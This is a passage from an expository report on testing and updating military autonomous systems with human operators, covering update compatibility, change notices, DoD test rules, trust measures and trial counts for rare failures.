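Each average covers five runs. A run in which the robot got stuck counted as 200 seconds, so much of the improvement came from the robot no longer getting stuck. The return to default settings is an important safeguard, because for one tight spot the software cut the margin around obstacles from 30 centimetres to two, and such a small margin would be dangerous at speed in the open.

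One of the researchers made the corrections, so the experiment doesn't show that soldiers could make them. *APPLE* (2021) requires less of the user, who only rates the robot's driving as good or bad. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a study by Duke University and the Army laboratory, provides better evidence about untrained people. Fifty adults watched software learn simple computer games and moved a mouse to show how well it was doing. A second program learned to imitate their ratings and kept rating the software after they stopped. Ten minutes of human feedback raised the success rate by up to 30% over software that learned without it. The games, which included hide-and-seek in a maze, were much simpler than operating a vehicle in combat.

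Approving changes to the system is the harder problem. The U.S. Army's *Army robots get driver education for difficult tasks* (2020) describes a hypothetical case in which a soldier finds a river in friendly territory and steers a loaded robot across until the software can show that it has learned to cross safely. The article also quotes the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, on the unsolved problem of certifying that a machine that keeps learning won't pick up behaviour outside its intended use. If every squad trains its own robot, a soldier who borrows another squad's robot may find that it behaves differently.

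### Direct feedback in Ukraine

Ukrainian units often take their problems straight to the manufacturer. The undated column in 24 Kanal describes a ground robot that had to pass under a bridge where its operator would lose the link. The unit asked for a solution on the day of the mission. By evening the developers had a first version of a function that let the robot drive itself under the bridge, and the mission was the function's first real test. Afterwards they used the soldiers' comments to improve it, gave it its own controls and released it for both new robots and those already in service.

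UNIAN's *Украинская компания Frontline Robotics меняет представления НАТО о производстве оружия*, citing Business Insider, reports that Frontline Robotics makes up to 20 small changes a month and a major upgrade every six months. Soldiers send the company comments and videos around the clock. Territorial defence representatives say enemy countermeasures can make a weapon useless within four to eight weeks, in which case a six-monthly upgrade would arrive too late.

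Direct contact also reveals needs that would not show up in a laboratory. In July 2026 the news site LB.ua quoted an officer of Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, who said that some manufacturers still expect crews to spend half an hour putting up masts and connecting cables. Under fire, crews have about two minutes to unload and get away.

But the arrangement depends largely on goodwill. Arsen Zhumadilov, who heads Ukraine's defence procurement agency, told LB.ua that its contracts set no requirements for servicing and no penalties for ignoring complaints. He suggested that future contracts might require a response within 24 hours. Some crews service their drones themselves. Lika Volovych, a veteran who runs battle support at the drone company NOCTIS, believes crews should not have to resolder and configure their own drones, RBC-Ukraine reported in November 2026. Repairs by crews can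 also leave two drones of the same model behaving differently.

A formal release process requires more checks before first use. For autonomous weapons, US Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after a change to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. The Ukrainian robot's developers had a few hours and used the mission as the test. That was a reasonable risk if the worst likely result was a robot stuck under a bridge, but it would be reckless for software that decides when to fire. According to the column, changes to hardware, safety systems or the basic design need longer trials. The developers also limited the risk by trying the function on one robot before releasing it to all of them, and formal programmes could do the same to move faster. The Ukrainian examples come mostly from manufacturers, who don't say how many of their quick fixes failed.

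### Updates that make the team worse

Even a well-tested update can do harm if operators keep using the machine as they did before. Suppose a mine analyst has learned to trust the recognition software over sand and to check its results over rocks. If a new version makes fewer errors overall but more over sand, the analyst will keep checking the results over rocks and miss the additional errors over sand.

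*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect in an online game. Players judged whether objects were defective with advice from a program that was right 80% of the time. They earned four cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also buy a guaranteed correct answer, for no net gain or loss. The program's errors followed a pattern that players could learn, such as being wrong about blue squares. After 75 of the 150 rounds, its accuracy rose to 85%.

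When the update introduced no new errors, players' scores improved. When the updated system made errors on objects that the old version had judged correctly, players scored lower than they would have with no update. Under the game's payments, a player who knows the old pattern earns 3.2 cents per object on average. If all the new errors fall on objects where the player has learned to trust the system, the average drops to 0.2 cents until the player notices.

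The players saw the result of every choice immediately and gradually learned the new pattern. An analyst who dismisses a mine may not discover the mistake for weeks, if ever, so the harm could last much longer in the field.

Bansal and colleagues also proposed a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the earlier example of 60 new errors, it is 840 out of 900, or 93%. The score can be much lower after ordinary retraining. When they used 5,000 cases instead of 200 to retrain a model that predicted deaths in hospital, it became more accurate overall but kept only 40% of its earlier correct answers. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility and, up to a point, reduced accuracy only slightly.

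Language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) argued that a new version that can't give a better answer should at least stay consistent with what users expect. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined real updates to small models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved. The best warning sign for such failures depended on the task and the update. Sheng and Lu also tried sending risky cases back to the old model, which worked as a proof of concept but requires keeping both versions running. An operator who gives spoken orders could find that a familiar phrase produces a different plan after an update.

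People also tend to assume that a change they asked for was an improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected a program that moved around a grid collecting balls and avoiding lava. The program then switched to a new version, which could be better or worse. Participants who saw the two versions side by side on the board where the versions' scores differed most were significantly better at judging whether the update had helped than those who saw them on the original board or a random one. The advantage was especially clear when the update had made the program worse.

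### What a change notice should contain

The notice that operators receive could include the same kind of comparison. Engineers can replay stored missions with both versions and choose a mission where the behaviour clearly differs. They should also say how often such differences occur, since one dramatic example may make a small change look large. A notice about retrained signal recognition for the four aircraft might contain the following.

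| Part of the notice | Example |
|---|---|
| Version, vehicles and date | Version 4.2 on aircraft 1 and 2 from Monday; aircraft 3 and 4 keep version 4.1 |
| What the aircraft does differently | It usually stays in its sector when it picks up a jammer |
| What it now does worse | It misses 5 of 50 weak radars in tests, up from 2 |
| What the operator should do differently | Treat an early exit by aircraft 1 or 2 as a probable radar, no longer as a probable false alarm |
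| What stays the same | The lost-link rule and the fuel reserve |
| Demonstration | Minute 84 of the last mission, replayed with both versions |
| Limits of the tests | Stored recordings only; no flights yet in jamming |
| If something goes wrong | How to restore version 4.1, and whom to tell |

The fourth row matters most because the operators' old habit was correct until Monday and is still correct for aircraft 3 and 4. To check that they have understood the change, the briefer can ask them what an early exit by each aircraft would now mean.

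If a system changed 20 times a month, operators would soon stop reading the notices. Developers should therefore omit changes that do not affect the operator from the notices, and release the other changes together unless enemy action requires a faster release.

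## Testing whether operators can use the system

Software that detects more targets can still make the operator and machine perform worse together, so testing the machine alone can't show whether the pair is fit for use. Suppose the recognition software on the four aircraft flags 80 of every 100 trucks and very few rocks. Operators take its alerts seriously and confirm 95% of the flagged trucks, so 76 reach the commander. A new version flags 90 trucks but also hundreds of rocks. Operators get used to dismissing alerts and confirm only 70% of the flagged trucks, so 63 reach the commander. A test on stored images would reveal the extra false alarms but not how operators react to them.

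Testers have to expose operators to a system that is going wrong to find out whether they can recognise when it is outside its competence, as the Defense Science Board wanted.

### From watching operators to a field trial

Before there is anything to test, engineers watch crews plan, supervise and debrief, because people describing their own jobs tend to leave out habits they no longer notice. For example, an engineer who had visited a drone control room would have seen the dry-erase marks on the screens and asked what they were for. Ernst and colleagues began their cockpit design with an abstraction hierarchy, a chart that links a system's purpose to the functions and equipment that serve it, and then developed the display with several fighter pilots. Engineers can use an interdependence analysis to turn what they observe into requirements.

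The next step is a rough prototype, which may be only drawings of the screens. Testers can discover from drawings that operators can't find the abort button, but they need a simulator to find out whether operators would notice one aircraft turning towards the border while busy with another. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls testing of human-machine teaming and calibrated trust critical to avoiding costly rework.

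TECUMSA (Tasking and Execution of Collaborative Unmanned and Manned Systems with Autonomy) is a control station from which one operator, such as an air mission commander, directs crewed and uncrewed aircraft over a contested battlefield. Its software plans routes and assigns aircraft to tasks. The station went through three years of repeated design and evaluation. In two formal evaluations, a total of 15 Army aviators spent several hours each on simulated air assaults, which included reconnaissance, surveillance and dealing with threats.

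The designers wanted to know which controls would give the operator stable and reliable command of so many aircraft. The aviators called plays to hand continuous manual tasks to the automation. The evaluations also drew attention to the parts of the screen that helped aviators judge the situation against their own goals. The project therefore came to emphasize observability and directability, two of the three requirements of coactive design, as principles for both the interface and the whole team.

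Fifteen people are enough to find common problems. If a confusing symbol misleads one aviator in five, there is a 96% chance it will mislead at least one of the 15 (1 − 0.8¹⁵). If it misleads one in 100, the chance is only 14%. Small evaluations are therefore good for improving a design, but they provide little evidence about rare mistakes.

The last stage is a field trial with the people who will use the system. They should come from ordinary units and have had only the standard training course, unlike the OFFSET commanders, who had helped to develop their system. Testers should run missions with rested crews and with crews at the end of a night shift, each with both a clear and a jammed link, so that they can tell whether fatigue or jamming caused a failure. The developers should stay out of the room so that crews have to rely on the interface instead of asking an engineer for help.

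The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) matches the test to the operator's role. When a person must approve an action, testers should focus on whether the interface supports an informed decision. When a person supervises, testers should check that the system detects anomalies and raises an alert, and that the person responds effectively. When the machine works alone, testers should check that it stays within the intent it was given. The example mission needs all three kinds of test because one aircraft can lose contact through jamming and regain it within an hour.

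Two tools in the guidebook make field trials safer and more informative. Runtime assurance uses a simple, predictable program to monitor the autonomy software and take over if that software becomes unsafe, so testers can inject a fault without losing the aircraft. Cognitive instrumentation records what the software detected and how it chose its actions. When a mission fails, this record helps testers tell whether the operator misread a correct message or the machine sent a wrong one.

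### What US rules require

Most of the duty falls on the government office that runs a programme. The Pentagon calls the subject human systems integration, which covers staffing, training, safety and habitability as well as the design of controls and screens. The main instruction is DoDI 5000.95, which the Department of War's *Human Systems Integration* web page still cited in May 2026. A higher-level directive quoted on the same page requires programmes to start planning for human systems integration early.

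The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering of Defense Systems* (2023) requires the lead systems engineer to use a human-centred design process and have users check features and usability frequently. The engineer must also make sure somebody manages the human-related risks throughout the programme.

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020) requires actual operators to work through whole missions in a controlled environment during developmental testing. *DoDI 5000.98* (2024) replaced the earlier instruction's rules on operational testing, the trial of a system under realistic conditions, but not its rules on developmental testing.

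Operational testers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems must also follow the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). They have to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected range of performance, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The manual sets no pass marks for either. It doesn't apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, because test procedures for these are not yet mature. A language model that turns spoken orders into mission plans would therefore fall outside the manual, although the general instruction would still cover the system it belongs to.

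Contractors have to follow a technical standard when their contract calls for it. These are the main documents:

- MIL-STD-1472H sets general design criteria for military systems and equipment that people use. Intertek Inform's *MIL-STD-1472 Revision H* (2020), a catalogue page, lists it as current. A console can meet such criteria and still leave its operator unaware that an aircraft has left its sector.
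- MIL-STD-46855A sets requirements for the human engineering work itself, such as analysing tasks and testing designs. It appears in a list by Risser and Lacson (2015), so a buyer should check for a later revision before citing it.
- SAE International's *SAE6906 Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2019) covers the work of contractors and subcontractors from design to disposal. Buyers can tailor it to the size and stage of the contract.
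- A human systems integration programme plan describes how the contractor will organise this work. EverySpec's *DI-HFAC-81743A, Data Item Description* (2011) gives the specification for the plan.

For weapons, Directive 3000.09 adds its demand for an interface that trained operators readily understand.

These rules may soon change. GovWin IQ's *Defense Acquisition Transformation Efforts Target Supporting Systems and Processes* reports that the Pentagon's procurement overhaul calls for updating the 5000-series instructions to cut regulation. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, records a change on 8 April 2026 to the instruction that governs the whole framework. A developer should check which versions apply when signing a contract and again before each major test.

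### Five measures and their blind spots

No single measure shows whether a crew can use a system, because a crew can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | How testers obtain it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mission success | The share of missions that achieve their goal | Near misses, lucky results and harm outside the goal |
| Time to notice and correct a fault | Time from the start of the fault to the operator's first sign of noticing it, and to the vehicle's recovery | Faults that nobody noticed, unless testers count them separately |
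| Correct and incorrect reliance | How often operators accept right advice and reject wrong advice | Why they did so; a wild guess can be correct |
| Situation awareness probes | Questions about the mission, often asked while the simulator is frozen | Whether operators act on what they know; the questions can also tell them what to watch |
| Workload ratings | The operator's own score, often from 0 to 100 | Short peaks, and spare attention that the operator didn't know was needed |

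Relying on mission success to judge a system can hide serious errors. An experiment with four simulated attack aircraft compared four versions of the software with increasing automation. The most automated version, which acted unless the operator objected, did best on several measures, but it also had more incidents in which an aircraft destroyed a friendly target by mistake. A commander who saw only the average scores would have chosen this version without knowing about those incidents.

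Average response times can mislead because they leave out operators who never respond. Suppose ten operators each have 90 seconds to turn an aircraft back from the border. Nine do so in time, taking 30 seconds on average, and one never notices the problem. The average recorded time is 30 seconds, which doesn't reflect the failure. It is better to report that nine out of ten corrected the fault within 90 seconds. Testers should also time noticing and correcting separately, because operators who are slow to notice a fault need a better alert, while those who are slow to correct it need better controls.

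A single workload rating at the end of a shift can also hide a short peak, such as the four-minute overload in the OFFSET exercise.

### Reported trust and observed reliance

Many studies ask operators how much they trust a machine, since a questionnaire is cheap and quick. But a high score is desirable only if the machine is reliable enough to justify it, and even a suitable score doesn't show that operators trust the machine at the right moments. Suppose two operators each rate their trust in the planning software at five out of seven, then receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Both might accept 80 recommendations, but one could accept only the right ones while the other accepts all 20 wrong ones and rejects 20 right ones.

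| Result | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 20 | 4 | 16 |
| All recommendations accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 92 | 68 |

Both operators accept 80% of the recommendations, which matches the software's reliability. But operator B accepts right and wrong ones at the same rate, and would have done better by accepting everything. The total number accepted does not show this difference, so testers have to count the right and wrong recommendations each operator accepted separately. To do that, they need to know which recommendations were wrong.

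Reported trust and actual choices can even move in opposite directions, as they did in the simulation study of search plans that Yurkovich describes.

The Department of Defense's manual lists "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system" as an item for operational testers. This is a weak test, because a system that its users trust far too much could pass. The manual's item on reacting to unexpected behaviour is a much better test, since it depends on what the user does.

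Operators' opinions still help explain why they behave as they do, and sometimes testers have little other evidence. In a German simulator trial, eight professional army aviators flew full missions with and without an AI mission planner. The sample was too small for firm statistics, so the main evidence was the aviators' feedback. They rated the planner's advice as more helpful than obstructive, which is a good reason to continue developing the planner but doesn't show that they would reject a bad plan.

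Testers can observe how much operators rely on the system by giving them some wrong recommendations without warning. But if three recommendations in eight are wrong, as in Mercado's experiment, operators soon learn to check everything. The error rate in the test should match the real system's, but if that rate is 2%, 1,000 recommendations will contain only about 20 errors.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

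Rare failures are the hardest to test for. Suppose that operators correct an injected fault in all of 59 independent trials. If their true failure rate were 5%, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. Since that is less than 5%, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, but not that it is zero.

For any other limit *p*, the number of failure-free trials needed is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up. A limit of 1% requires 299 trials. The last column below assumes one fault per three-hour mission and two missions a day in one simulator.

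| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Time with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 30 days |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 150 days |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | About 4,740 | About 1,500 days |

Testers could save time by putting ten faults into each mission, but the operator would then expect them. The trials also have to be independent, which they usually aren't if the same people repeat them. In the worst case, each operator either always catches the fault or always misses it. Then 300 trials by ten operators provide only as much information as ten trials, and ten successes rule out only failure rates above 26%.

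Those 299 trials also cover only one kind of fault in one set of conditions. Testing both rested and tired crews, each with clear and jammed links, to the same limit would take 1,196 trials. An update that changes the display or the aircraft's behaviour may force testers to start again. Few programmes have that many spare operators or a design that stays fixed for that long, so few run such a test.

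A 1% limit on missed faults isn't always necessary. If the fault occurs in one mission out of 100 and operators miss it less than 5% of the time, they will miss it in fewer than one mission in 2,000. That may be acceptable for a reconnaissance aircraft that leaves its sector, but probably not for a weapon.

Where the operators' failure rate isn't acceptable, designers can add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the operator, such as an onboard rule that turns the aircraft back before the border. A computer can test this rule thousands of times overnight. But a faulty compass could cause errors in both the rule and the operator's display, so testers can't simply multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both safeguards will fail.

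### What official testers have found

The Department of Defense's guidebook describes the department's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as neither comprehensive nor mature. It says that current test strategies rely on single-use test cases that don't account for people and machines working as partners. Developers often have few resources for measuring human performance. Test interfaces frequently don't show clearly what the system is doing and what its priorities are, which makes it hard to compare designs. The guidebook doesn't say how many programmes each of these problems affects.

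Its most concrete evidence comes from a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. Before the flight tests, a team of experts applied system-theoretic process analysis, in which analysts ask what would happen if each command in a system were missing, wrong, badly timed, too long or too short. They then look for the causes of these problems, including misunderstandings between people and software.

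The aircraft had already been through its mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. Some handovers between the human and the software were ambiguous. The manoeuvre for safely switching from software to human control might have been unsafe. The protection meant to keep the aircraft within its flight limits was inadequate.

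The count of 50 needs some caution, because the guidebook doesn't rank the issues by severity and the method doesn't estimate how likely each one is. The guidebook also warns that the quality of such an analysis depends heavily on the experts. The ambiguous handovers are still a revealing find, because reviews that examine the aircraft and the pilot's procedures separately can easily miss a gap between them. Fixing such a gap during the analysis costs far less than fixing it after a crash.

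Tests of real programmes can also leave the main question unanswered. For example, nobody could say how far analysts should rely on the Knifefish software without trial data on telling mines from rocks.

### An acceptance list for the example mission

A buyer should set the pass criteria before the trial, when nobody knows which ones the system will fail. The list below is for the four-aircraft mission, and its thresholds are illustrative. Crews must succeed in 59 out of 59 trials where a failure could cause serious, irreversible harm, and in 18 out of 20 elsewhere.

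| Phase | What the crew must do | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Turn a written order into a plan | An independent officer finds that the plan matches the order in 18 of 20 trials, each within an hour |
| Programming | Find a planted error, such as a wrong sector or a missing lost-link rule | Found before launch in 18 of 20 trials |
| Programming | Predict what an aircraft will do if it loses its link | Right place and action at three set times in 18 of 20 trials |
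| Execution | Turn back an aircraft that is heading for the border | Done within 90 seconds in 59 of 59 trials |
| Execution | Recall an aircraft, and recognise when it has not obeyed | Correct in 59 of 59 trials, including some with lost messages |
| Execution | Judge the software's recommendations | At least 90% of right ones accepted and 90% of wrong ones rejected |
| Execution | Deal with two faults at once | The more urgent one handled first in 18 of 20 trials |
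| Execution | Hand over to a relief operator | The newcomer knows the position, task and fuel of all four aircraft in 18 of 20 trials |
| Debriefing | Mark the ground that no aircraft searched | Every planted gap found within 30 minutes in 18 of 20 trials |
| Debriefing | Explain why an aircraft left its plan | The true cause found from the records in 18 of 20 trials |

At least half the trials of each item should involve tired crews, and half the execution trials should involve jamming. A crew can't turn back an aircraft that is out of contact, so for the two items with 59 trials the jamming should affect other aircraft and add to the operator's load.

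Success in 18 of 20 trials is a modest standard, because the true success rate could still be as low as 72%. It is suitable only for errors that somebody has another chance to catch, such as when a second person reviews the plan. Developers also should not be free to repeat a failed test until the system passes. If crews succeed 80% of the time, they have a 21% chance of passing any one test, but a 50% chance of passing at least one of three. After a failure, the developer should make a change and report it, and the new test should use crews who haven't seen the scenarios.
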